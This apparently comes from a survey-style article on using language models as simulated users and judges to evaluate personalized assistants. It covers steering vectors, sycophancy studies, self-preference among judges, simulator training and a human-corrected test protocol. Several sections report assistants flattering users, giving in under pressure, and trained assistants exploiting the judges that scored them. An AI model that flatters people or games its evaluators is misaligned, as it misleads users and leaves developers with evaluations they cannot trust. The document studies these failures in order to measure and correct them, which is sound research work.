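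A common explanation for simulated users' polite, patient manner is assistant bias. Developers train models to be helpful, cooperative and focused on the task, and a model playing a user tends to stay that way. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this bias in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text.

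They took 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, on a wide range of topics. The model Qwen 3.5 9B reflected on each conversation twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. The researchers recorded its activations at the start of each reflection and subtracted one from the other. Because both reflections concern the same conversation, most of what relates to the topic should cancel. The average difference over all *N* conversations is the user role vector:

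**v** = (1/*N*) × the sum over all conversations of (**h**(user) − **h**(assistant)).

Here **h** is the activation at one chosen layer of the model. To make the model act more like a user, the researchers add a multiple of this vector to the activations while it writes, a method known as steering:

**h**′ = **h** + *α* × |**h**| × **v** / |**v**|.

The vertical bars stand for length, so *α* sets the size of the push relative to the activation's length. For example, if an activation had only two numbers, (3, 4), its length would be 5. If the user direction were (1, 0), steering with *α* = 0.2 would add 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the first number and give (4, 4).

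Steering made the model's requests more like a user's. Its normal request for help with flat-pack furniture mentioned reviewing the manual, organizing the parts and putting everything together correctly and securely. With steering, it said hi and asked for help assembling the furniture. A model judge, whose ratings agreed well with human ones, scored how much requests resembled a user's on a scale from 1 to 5. The strongest steering at the most responsive layers raised the average from 1.51 to 3.76, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05.

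Steering was less useful for predicting when users would leave a conversation. Jeong and colleagues took 735 real conversations, each with eight turns, and asked the model after every turn whether the user would continue or leave. The model predicted leaving in 48% of conversations without steering and in 67% with the strongest steering. However, it identified the correct turn in at most 5.9% of conversations, while choosing one of the eight turns at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

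The higher rate of leaving did not in itself make the simulated users more realistic. According to a caption in the paper, the rate counts users who leave before the final turn, and the real users in these conversations all stayed until the eighth turn. If so, stronger steering mostly produced more simulated users who gave up too early. At the strongest setting, the model predicted leaving after the first turn in about 15% of all conversations.

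Exaggeration also appeared in a test where the model played students struggling with math. Real students expressed doubt in 33.7% of their messages and made mistakes in 9.7%. The strongest steering raised the model's doubts from 39.4% to 57.2% and its mistakes from 12.7% to 24.7%. But it also raised misunderstandings from 3.6% to 18.9%, much closer to the human rate of 21.5%.

The most important problem for tests of personalized assistants is that steering made the model express individual profiles less distinctly. Under the strongest steering, the model's resemblance to a particular student fell from 3.49 to 3.20 on a five-point scale when it had a profile of the student's writing style, and from 3.19 to 2.97 when it had a profile of how the student worked through problems. A judge model also compared four versions of each conversation, from no steering to the strongest. The most strongly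 steered version expressed the profile least distinctly in about 39% of comparisons, compared with 25% expected by chance.

This is plausible because the researchers made the vector by averaging over many conversations. The average describes users in general, so steering with it moves both Ana and Ben toward a typical user. A written profile also did much more than steering to make the simulator resemble a given student. Adding a profile raised the overall score from 2.57 to 3.43, while steering without one raised it only from 2.61 to 2.73.

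The user role vector is more promising as a diagnostic. In conversations without steering, simulators whose activations lay further in the user direction resembled real users more closely, with a correlation of 0.43 (0.31 after accounting for message length). The activations also moved back toward the assistant's side as conversations continued. Most of the experiments used a single small model, so this drift may be weaker or stronger in the models developers usually use as simulators.

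### What people approve of

Whether simulated users are wrong to reward agreeable answers depends on what people reward. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: a baseline with no special instructions, an "objective" assistant instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two assistants instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective assistant ended with the right one 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic assistant and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

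Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the assistants. On five-point scales, the objective assistant averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. It scored 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic assistant. People were significantly less satisfied with the objective assistant than with any of the others.

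Extra sycophancy brought no significant gain over the baseline, perhaps because the baseline already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of questions. Participants may also have disliked the objective assistant's tone rather than its disagreement, and Naveed and Fain say their experiment can't separate the two. A developer whose honest assistant gets low ratings could try giving it a warmer tone before making it less honest.

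Other experiments also found that people approve of sycophancy. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another assistant to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

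A simulator that never rewarded agreement would therefore predict human ratings badly. Agreement is also sometimes appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined human choices between answers, the kind of data developers use to train assistants. The preferred answers were only somewhat more validating than the rejected ones, and the differences were often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

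People also differ in how much agreement they want. Of the 500 participants, 45.4% chose the neutral or challenging assistant, so a simulator that predicts the sycophantic one for everybody would be wrong about them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users who noticed its flattery found its feedback meaningless as a result, while others valued the support. A profile that lists Ana's hobbies and hotel preferences doesn't show how she would react to flattery.

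Model raters can also give high scores for reasons unrelated to flattery. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations between people and the customer-service agent, using the same short scales as the people. Its ratings were 1.11 points higher than theirs on how human the agent seemed and 0.83 points higher on willingness to use it again, but 0.15 points lower on completing the task. If such a rater favors a human manner, it can rank a charming assistant above one that completes the task.

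### Approval and benefit

An accurate simulated user favors praise as much as the real person does. If Ana plans to photograph birds in the open in Singapore from noon until three, both she and her simulated copy may prefer an assistant that praises the plan to one that warns her about the heat. The real Ana may change her mind after three hours in the sun. Asking the simulator to rate the plan again "after the trip" would only produce another prediction, because the simulation doesn't include the actual trip.

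*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that the answers people rated more highly could also harm their judgment. But the second experiment by Naveed and Fain found no such harm. In it, 198 people each drafted two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four assistants. The emails improved by an average of about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and their final quality did not differ significantly between assistants. The emails were short and simple, so bad advice could do little damage.

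Developers can test whether the assistant served the user separately from whether the simulated user approved. They can check opening hours, walking distances and heat warnings without asking anyone's opinion. For outcomes that depend on the person, such as whether Ana enjoyed the trip, they need to ask the real user later.

### Models that favor their own family

The third complaint, that simulators share errors with related assistants, rests mostly on research into model judges. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles and then compare their own summaries with ones by the other models and by people. All three favored their own. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time without special training. When the researchers trained models to recognize their own text, the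 models that got better at recognizing it also favored it more.

A judge may favor its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with objectively correct answers. Much of capable models' self-preference was justified, but judges also favored their own answers when those answers were wrong, especially on problems they were bad at solving. Letting a judge reason at length before deciding reduced this bias.

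Developers rarely use the same model as both assistant and simulator, but they often use two from one company. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favor answers from models in their own family. The study used a larger and a smaller model from each of four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), and every family judged pairs of answers from all four. No model judged its own text.

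Awuni and colleagues measured judges' bias toward their own model family by keeping the answers fixed and comparing the judges. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of their comparisons with a Qwen judge and 54.4% on average with the other judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Yi's answers won 49.7% with a Yi judge and 42.1% with the others, also a difference of 7.6 points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero. That method confuses bias with quality, since Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, and any fair judge would also favor Qwen's.

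The advantage averaged 6.7 points across all four families. It may partly come from familiarity. The judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that this correlation doesn't prove the cause. Human ratings of some of the answers did not explain the advantage, though the two raters agreed with each other only moderately.

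Self-preference does not appear in every model or study. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges, but not in Llama or Mistral ones. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores from the models' scores and found no significant family preference in any of the three families it tested. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, judges were slightly more lenient toward their own family, but not enough to substantially change the comparison between models. Where self-preference does occur, hiding the models' names does little to reduce it, removing only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*.

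None of these judges played a user. A simulated user might show a stronger preference for assistants from its own model family, because it also writes the messages and may phrase them in ways a related assistant handles well. The preference might instead be weaker if the persona draws the simulated user's attention to other things.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A suitable experiment would use one model from each of three companies as both a simulated user and an assistant, and pair every simulator with every assistant, for nine combinations. All the simulators would play the same real people, using personas that no model in the experiment wrote. Those people would also talk to and rate all three assistants.

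The table shows invented average ratings from such an experiment, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Who gave the ratings | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60 | 62 | 54 |
| Simulator A | 76 | 72 | 64 |
| Simulator B | 64 | 72 | 58 |
| Simulator C | 68 | 70 | 68 |

Simulator A overrates assistants B and C by 10 points each, so its ratings are generally too high. It overrates assistant A, which comes from the same company, by 16 points, and the extra 6 points are its family preference. Simulators B and C also have a family preference of 6 points. The preference matters for simulator A, which ranks assistant A first, while people prefer assistant B.

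Averaging the three simulators' ratings gives 69.3, 71.3 and 63.3, which puts the assistants in the same order as people's ratings, with the same gaps between them. Each assistant benefits from one related simulator, so the family preferences cancel out. But all three averages are 9.3 points too high. Human ratings are needed to detect this error, and they would also be needed if all three simulators overrated the same assistant, for example because it flatters them.

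To find out where a family preference comes from, the researchers would have each model rate its own conversations and those of the other simulators. If simulator A favors assistant A even in simulator B's conversations, the preference comes from the rating. If every rater scores assistant A higher in simulator A's conversations, the assistant probably responds better to messages from a related model.

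### Sycophancy scores with three simulators

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that resembles this design but has no human users. In this benchmark, a simulated user pressures an assistant over five messages, for example to approve a misleading report. A separate model, GLM-5.3-Flash, then checks the conversation for sycophancy and for failure to acknowledge the feelings and circumstances the user shared. The second fault is common in assistants that strongly prioritize accuracy.

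The researchers crossed three assistants with three simulators and used 100 scenarios for each kind of failure. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the assistant was sycophantic.

| Assistant | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as user | Gemma 4 26B as user | GPT-6 Astra as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42% | 38% | 42% |
| GLM 5.3 | 57% | 62% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% | 70% | 72% |

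The choice of simulator barely changed the scores, and the three assistants ranked in the same order. One reason may be that each scenario specifies the pressure the user applies in every message. A naturally agreeable simulator has less chance to give way when its instructions tell it to insist.

Failures to acknowledge the user's feelings depended much more on the simulator. For the DeepSeek assistant, the failure rate rose from 17% with the DeepSeek simulator to 42% with GPT-6 Astra, and for the other two assistants it rose by more than 20 points. GPT-6 Astra repeated the user's painful feelings from one message to the next, so a detached assistant had more opportunities to ignore them. The assistants again ranked in the same order with all three simulators.

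In two of the combinations, the assistant and the simulator come from the same developer. The DeepSeek assistant was sycophantic in 42% of conversations with the DeepSeek simulator and in 40% on average with the other two. Gemini was sycophantic in 70% of conversations with Gemma, another Google model, and in about 70% with the others. These results show no sign that a shared developer affects sycophancy, but each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test could easily miss an effect as large as the 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues found among judges. The simulators in FIGS didn't rate the assistants, so any preference for answers from a related model could not have affected these scores.

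## Improving simulated users and checking their results

A developer whose simulated users don't behave like real ones can give them better profiles or train them on what real people write. Both help, but some error always remains, and the developer has to measure it.

### Profiles that describe how a person talks

*SimulatorArena* tested which details are worth including in a simulated user's profile. First, 107 people held 909 conversations with nine assistants, 450 about a math problem and 459 about a document such as an email or a blog post. The participants picked the problem or topic, typically spent more than 20 minutes on a conversation, and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played these users and rated the assistants in the simulated conversations.

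Without a profile, the simulated math students wrote about 90 words per message, while the real ones wrote 16. The researchers tried profiles with information about what the user knew about the problem or wanted in the document, their writing style, and their interaction style, such as message length and how often they asked for clarification. In tutoring, the interaction style alone worked best, raising Spearman's correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77. For documents, the full profile worked best, raising the correlation from 0.55 to 0.70. Writing style alone made little difference. The simulator also followed the interaction style less closely when the profile contained more details.

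GPT-4o extracted the profiles from the same conversations that the simulator was supposed to reproduce, so if a student kept asking the tutor to repeat things, the profile could include that. A developer simulating a new user would have to take these details from the user's earlier conversations, and the correlation might be lower.

GPT-4o also rated the real conversations, as in transcript judging. Its ratings correlated with the participants' at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. The error in the document task therefore seems to have come more from the simulated conversations than from GPT-4o's ratings.

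### Why a correlation of 0.7 can go with poor individual predictions

These correlations compare group averages. For each task, the researchers sorted the conversations into 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and either difficulty level or document type. Each group contains about 17 conversations, so one person's unusual reaction has little effect on the average.

Individual reactions varied a lot. When two people worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed in 78.5% of cases, and by more than one point in 41.9%. For people with the same math problem and assistant, the figures were 85.3% and 55.9%.

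A calculation shows how much averaging helps. Suppose the assistants' true average ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, and individual ratings scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 2. A simulator that knows every assistant's average exactly, but nothing about individuals, would have a correlation with single ratings of

1 / √(1² + 2²) = 0.45.

In averages over 16 people, the scatter shrinks to 2 / √16 = 0.5 points, and the correlation rises to

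1 / √(1² + 0.5²) = 0.89.

The simulator is the same in both cases, but averaging removes some of the variation it can't predict. The results of *SimulatorArena* are therefore compatible with those of PRISM-X, in which GPT-4o reproduced the group's preferences but predicted individual ones poorly.

The correlation also depends on how much the assistants differ. In the document task, people gave similar ratings to all the assistants except two small Phi-3 models. When the researchers later used their best simulators to compare 18 assistants, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 for the conversation about the document, while Phi-3 Medium scored 5.57. Simulated users could identify the weak assistant, but a developer choosing between two of the others would often have to rely on a difference of a few hundredths of a point.

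Simulated users are attractive mainly because they cost less than people. Depending on the task, a conversation cost 9 or 10 cents with a profiled simulator and $5.33 or $6.50 with a person.

### Interviews and long surveys

Some researchers collect much more information about each person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as each of these people. It matched the person's own answer 60.4% of the time when given only demographics, 69.4% with the interview, and 72.8% with the interview and the person's other survey answers. Always giving the most common answer would have matched 59.3%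 of the time. Participants repeated their own answers two weeks later 79.5% of the time, so the richest profiles closed roughly two thirds of the gap between the demographics-only score and people's consistency with themselves.

The interviews did not help predict how participants played economic games for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey.

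Digital twins based on surveys did worse on unfamiliar questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared the twins with their human counterparts in 19 new studies. Their accuracy score measures closeness, so answering 6 instead of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 earns 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulated people with only demographics, 0.734 for a model with no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The survey answers made more difference to the correlation with individual answers, which rose from 0.145 with demographics alone to 0.197. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) also found no improvement in accuracy for the same kind of twin, with scores of 0.765 for demographics and 0.757 for 500 of the person's own answers.

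Much of the difference between the two projects may come from how relevant the information about each person was to the questions. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly answered about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The studies by Peng and colleagues covered new material, such as whether a person would share a particular article. Rating an assistant is also new material if the interview didn't cover assistants.

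A developer probably doesn't need a two-hour interview with each user either. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Ten minutes of questions about how Ana likes an assistant to behave might therefore be a better use of time than asking for her life story, although neither team tested this.

### Training a model on real users' messages

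Giving a model a better user profile doesn't remove its habits as an assistant. Steering its activations can weaken those habits, but Jeong and colleagues found that strong steering also weakened individual profiles. Another approach is to train the simulator on what users write. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this with about 344,000 WildChat conversations to produce a model called UserLM.

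Naous and colleagues trained UserLM to predict the user's side of a conversation, whereas developers normally train a model to predict the assistant's side. In each training example, the model received a short description of the user's goal and the conversation so far, and had to predict the user's next message. A conversation with three user messages gave four examples, the last of which trained the model to stop. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions in general terms. Developers need a description to direct the simulator to a task, but the simulator would merely repeat a very detailed one.

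The starting point was a Llama model without assistant training. Starting from one with assistant training gave worse results, probably because that training had moved it further from the way people write.

One test measured how often simulated users slip into acting like the assistant. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in its role only 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in its role 80% of the time, so a better assistant is not necessarily a better simulated user. UserLM did so 94% of the time, and it was also much better at ending a conversation where the real user had ended it.

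As an assistant on math and coding tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but the experiment included no human users for comparison. Some of the drop may also come from harder tasks, because UserLM often added requirements, such as a ban on certain built-in functions.

A comparison with real conversations supports UserLM more directly. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had seven simulators attempt the same tasks as the users in 1,000 real conversations. UserLM came closest to the real users on most measures, including the feedback they gave and how much they revealed about themselves. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation and UserLM wrote 90, while the prompted models wrote between 309 and 2,102. However, some of the conversations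 came from WildChat, which gave UserLM an advantage.

Giving a simulated user a specific persona can make it talk about itself too much. In the same comparison, the researchers ran each of the three prompted models once as "a human user" and once with a persona suited to the task, such as an adult who has just learned that they have diabetes. With the persona, all three became less realistic in what they revealed about themselves.

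UserLM imitates users in general, so it can't stand in for Ana. It also writes messages but doesn't rate anything, so a developer still needs a judge.

### Training a model on how a person reacts

In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users to represent particular people. They argue that a model trained to copy someone's wording may learn that the person likes emojis but miss that the person disagrees. They therefore trained their model to describe the person's reaction as well as write the reply.

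During training, the model reads a new text, such as a news story, and a profile that another model wrote by summarizing up to 20 of the person's earlier posts or comments. It then writes several descriptions of one aspect of the person's likely reaction: a belief, a goal, an emotion, a value, a stance or a way of communicating. A judge model scores these descriptions side by side against what the person actually wrote, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. After training, the model reasons about these aspects before it writes a reply.

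On six datasets covering about 26,000 people, HumanLM scored on average 16.3% higher than the best alternative in relative terms, but the absolute scores were low. A judge model measured how well each reply captured the main points of the real one, and HumanLM averaged about 13%, compared with about 10% for the same model without this training.

Wu and colleagues also ran a live study in which 111 participants replied to a Reddit post and compared their reply with those of three simulators. Of the participants, 55.9% rated HumanLM's reply as mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, versus 45.0% for the best alternative. Few tests of simulated users include such first-person judgments, but these concern opinions about a post, not about an assistant. The dataset of conversations with assistants had no user profiles, because the researchers couldn't identify its users precisely. It is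 therefore unknown how well HumanLM can predict a particular person's rating of an assistant.

### Whether people notice what a simulator rewards

A simulator that writes realistic messages may still be of little use for choosing an assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured simulators' usefulness by comparing the assistants trained with them. They trained copies of one small assistant in conversations with different simulated users, while model judges scored the conversations. One simulator was a Qwen model told to play a user, and another was the same model after training on the user side of WildChat, much like UserLM. To compare the assistants, 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants at a time and chose the better answer at every step.

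The table shows the judges' scores, from 0 to 100, and how often people preferred each trained assistant to the original one.

| Assistant's training partner | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the trained user | People's preference over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original assistant) | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

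In conversations with the role-playing user, the assistant it had helped to train scored 20 points higher than the original, but people did not notice an improvement. These conversations also showed almost no difference between the two trained assistants, though people preferred the one from the last row in 57.3% of direct comparisons. Conversations with the trained user showed a 9.6-point gap between the two, so by this standard the trained user was clearly the better simulator.

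The more realistic simulated user was still imperfect. Even in conversations with it, the assistant in the second row scored 12 points higher than the original. The judges that scored these conversations had also provided the rewards during training, so both assistants may have learned what those judges score highly. Making the simulated user more realistic does not correct bias in the judges.

Using a larger model for the role-playing user did not significantly improve the assistant, but larger trained simulated users did produce better assistants on a benchmark of real requests. Short personas such as "impatient" helped the role-playing user somewhat but did not close the gap.

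Suh and colleagues suggest an easy check based on these results. If an assistant performs as well as its competitors with one user simulator but worse than them with another, it has probably adapted to the first simulator. None of their assistants was personalized, so the check still needs to be tested on personalized assistants.

*ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes another check, which uses a deliberately bad assistant. In its shopping experiment, people talked either to a helpful assistant or to one that misread their requests and searched badly. A simulator that had learned only from conversations with the helpful assistant was then tested with the bad one. It showed more frustration and rejected more suggestions, as people had. So did a simulator that received examples of human conversations in its instructions. A simulator with only general instructions remained polite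 and patient. A developer can run this test before any other, because a simulated user that tolerates a useless assistant is unlikely to notice when one assistant is slightly worse than another.

### How results change with the simulator and the users

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) measured how much a test result depends on the model that plays the user. They kept GPT-4o as the customer-service agent in the retail tasks of τ-bench and changed only the simulated customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two developers tested their agents with different simulators, a nine-point gap between the agents could come entirely from the simulators.

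The researchers then had people from four countries play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by how many times out of five the agent succeeded when GPT-4o played the customer. For each group of people, they calculated a calibration error, which is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers at the same level. The table shows the results for participants aged 18 to 34.

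| Real customers | Calibration error (points) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Among Americans of all ages, the error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

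With simulated customers, the success rate averaged over the six levels is 50% by design, and the first group in the table achieved almost exactly the same rate. But the calibration error for this group is 13 points, because the agent did better than expected on some tasks and worse on others. A developer who compared only the overall rates would have thought the simulation was nearly perfect.

Even a perfect simulator would produce some of this calibration error. If the agent completes a task 20% of the time, it has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, which would put the task in the 0% level and make real customers seem to do better than the simulation predicted. But every group did tasks from the same levels, so this effect can't easily explain why the error was so much larger for some groups. A developer who checks a simulator only on the people who are easiest to recruit may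 therefore underestimate its error for everyone else.

Conversations with real and simulated customers also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with each kind of customer. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with real ones. Real customers usually caused the failures themselves, for example by misunderstanding a question or complying only partly. An agent has to cope with such customers, and the simulation contained too few of them.

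### Errors that several simulators share

Seshadri and colleagues recommend testing with several simulators. Averaging their results helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. If every pair had this correlation and the judges were equally accurate, the ten together would be worth

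10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

independent judges, and no number of additional ones would bring the total above five. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

One reason judges overrate other models is that they mark a wrong answer correct when they would have given it themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overestimated models weaker than themselves for this reason, especially models from their own family.

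*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how much of simulators' error is shared. Six language models answered 60 opinion questions as randomly chosen people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared the share of simulated people giving each answer with the share in real national surveys. The method splits the errors into three parts. Suppose two simulators overestimate support for a proposal by 17 and 11 percentage points in Kenya, and by 13 and 7 in Japan.

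The four errors average 12 points, which is the part both simulators share in both countries. The simulators' average error is 14 points in Kenya and 10 in Japan, so the error they share is 2 points above the overall average in Kenya and 2 points below it in Japan. The remaining +3 points for one simulator and −3 for the other are specific to each simulator.

In the real data, 58% of the variance in the errors was shared by all six simulators. This consisted of about 38% of the total variance that was constant across countries and about 20% that varied between them. The remaining 42% was specific to individual simulators. Only this last part makes the simulators disagree, so a developer who looks for disagreement will miss the errors that all six share.

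Researchers can use people's answers from some countries to estimate the constant part of the simulators' error and correct it in others. For each possible answer, Zerhoudi calculated how far the simulators' average was off in seven countries and subtracted that amount from the predictions for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. To check whether an arbitrary adjustment would also have helped, Zerhoudi subtracted corrections from other questions, and the error rose to 24.6 points. The correction worked best on questions where the error was most constant across the first seven countries.

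The constant part of the error also cancels when a researcher only wants the difference between two countries. The average error was still 16.6 points for differences, compared with 19.9 for single countries, because the other parts remain.

Disagreement was still useful for deciding what to check. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as wrong if it was clearly more than 10 points off. For differences between countries, a wrong estimate showed more disagreement than an acceptable one 87% of the time, and for single countries 71% of the time. But agreement among the six simulators was poor evidence that they were right. Of the estimated differences with a clear verdict, 63.7% were wrong, and setting aside the fifth of all differences with the most disagreement lowered this only to 54.8%.

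### What shared error does to a comparison of assistants

Zerhoudi's data are answers to national surveys, not ratings of assistants, so the 58% and 65% figures can't be assumed to hold for tests of personalization. The reasoning still applies. A bias that is the same for two assistants cancels when a developer compares them, but Zerhoudi points out that whether it is the same has to be tested.

The table shows two invented cases. Assistant A flatters its users and assistant B does not.

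| Who gave the ratings | Assistant A | Assistant B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60 | 66 | B leads by 6 |
| Simulators that overrate both by 10 | 70 | 76 | B leads by 6 |
| Simulators that overrate only A by 10 | 70 | 66 | A leads by 4 |

A developer comparing two assistants will still choose the right one if the simulated users overrate both by 10 points, although both scores will be too high. If the simulated users overrate only the flattering assistant, the developer will choose the wrong one, even when all the simulated users agree.

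Earlier versions of an assistant could serve the same purpose as Zerhoudi's first seven countries. If simulators overrated each of the last five versions by about 10 points, a developer could reasonably subtract 10 from the simulators' rating of the next one. This stops working if the new version changes something that affects simulators and people differently, such as using a warmer tone or mentioning the user's hobbies more often. Developers of personalized assistants tend to make such changes, and they need new human ratings when they do.

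A fairly small number of human ratings can expose a large bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a student tests a plain-writing mode for a program that gives feedback. The judge prefers long answers and the plain ones are shorter, so its scores show no measurable effect. The student then rates 15 randomly chosen outputs from each version without knowing which version produced them. When these ratings are used to correct the judge's scores, the plain-writing mode scores higher. Fifteen ratings per version were enough because the bias was strong, and a subtler bias would require more.

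### A test protocol

Suppose a developer wants to replace an assistant with a new version that uses more of what it remembers about each user. People would rate both versions from 0 to 100, and the developer decides in advance that a 3-point lead for the new version would justify the change.

The developer draws 400 users at random from those who agree to take part. Their personas contain facts from their own earlier messages, a description of how they interact with assistants, and their answers to a few questions about what they want from one. The developer doesn't use a model to add hobbies or opinions to the personas. If some groups of users speak differently or come from other countries, the sample has to include enough people from each group to check that group separately.

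Models from at least three families then play each user with both versions. None of them should come from the assistant's model family, and at least one should have been trained on real users' messages. A separate judge model from yet another family, given the same persona, compares the conversations. It rates each pair in both orders, and the developer averages the two ratings to balance out position bias. Each simulator's results should stay visible next to the overall average. If the new version is 12 points ahead with one simulator and 2 points behind with another, the average lead of 5 points means little.

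The judge also rates all the conversations without a persona, and again with somebody else's persona. For example, it would rate Ana's wildlife plan on behalf of Ben, who likes noise and food. If the new version leads by 8 points with the right persona and by 7 with either no persona or the wrong one, little of its lead comes from fitting the user. It may be a better assistant in general, or the judge may score it higher for the way it mentions personal details.

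Adding two assistants to the test helps to interpret the scores. One is deliberately bad, and simulated users that don't rate it much lower than the others are unsuitable for the test. The other is the old version with instructions to flatter the user. If these instructions raise its ratings far more among simulated users than among people, the simulators have the kind of bias that doesn't cancel out when versions are compared.

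For the human sample, the developer draws 100 of the 400 users at random. These users try both versions on their own tasks, in random order and without knowing which is which, and rate them. Cases where a judge is uncertain may also be worth showing to people, but they can't replace the random sample because they aren't typical.

The human ratings then correct the simulated result:

corrected lead = simulated lead for all 400 users + average of (human lead − simulated lead) for the 100 users.

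Suppose the new version leads by 8 points in the simulation of all 400 users. Among the 100 users who also gave ratings, it leads by 7 points in the simulation but only 1 point in their own ratings. The corrected lead is 8 + (1 − 7) = 2 points.

If the gap between a user's own result and the simulated one has a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of this estimate is 20 / √100 = 2 points. The 95% margin of error is then about 4 points either way, before adding the smaller uncertainty from the simulation itself. The true lead could be anywhere from −2 to 6 points, so the developer can't yet justify the change. For a group with only 20 people in the human sample, the margin would be about 9 points, so the check could reveal a serious bias against that group but not a moderate one.

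If the simulated ratings predict individual users' opinions poorly, they can even make the estimate less precise than the 100 human ratings alone. Statistical methods avoid this by giving the simulated ratings less weight when they predict individuals badly. The possible reduction in human ratings then depends on the correlation *r* between people's results and those of their simulated counterparts, which *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) treats as a limit on efficiency. With the best weighting, simulation can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction *r*². Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 for digital twins, which makes *r*² 0.04, so even with unlimited twins it would take about 96 people to match the precision of 100 people alone. At a correlation of 0.70 for individuals, 51 people would be enough.
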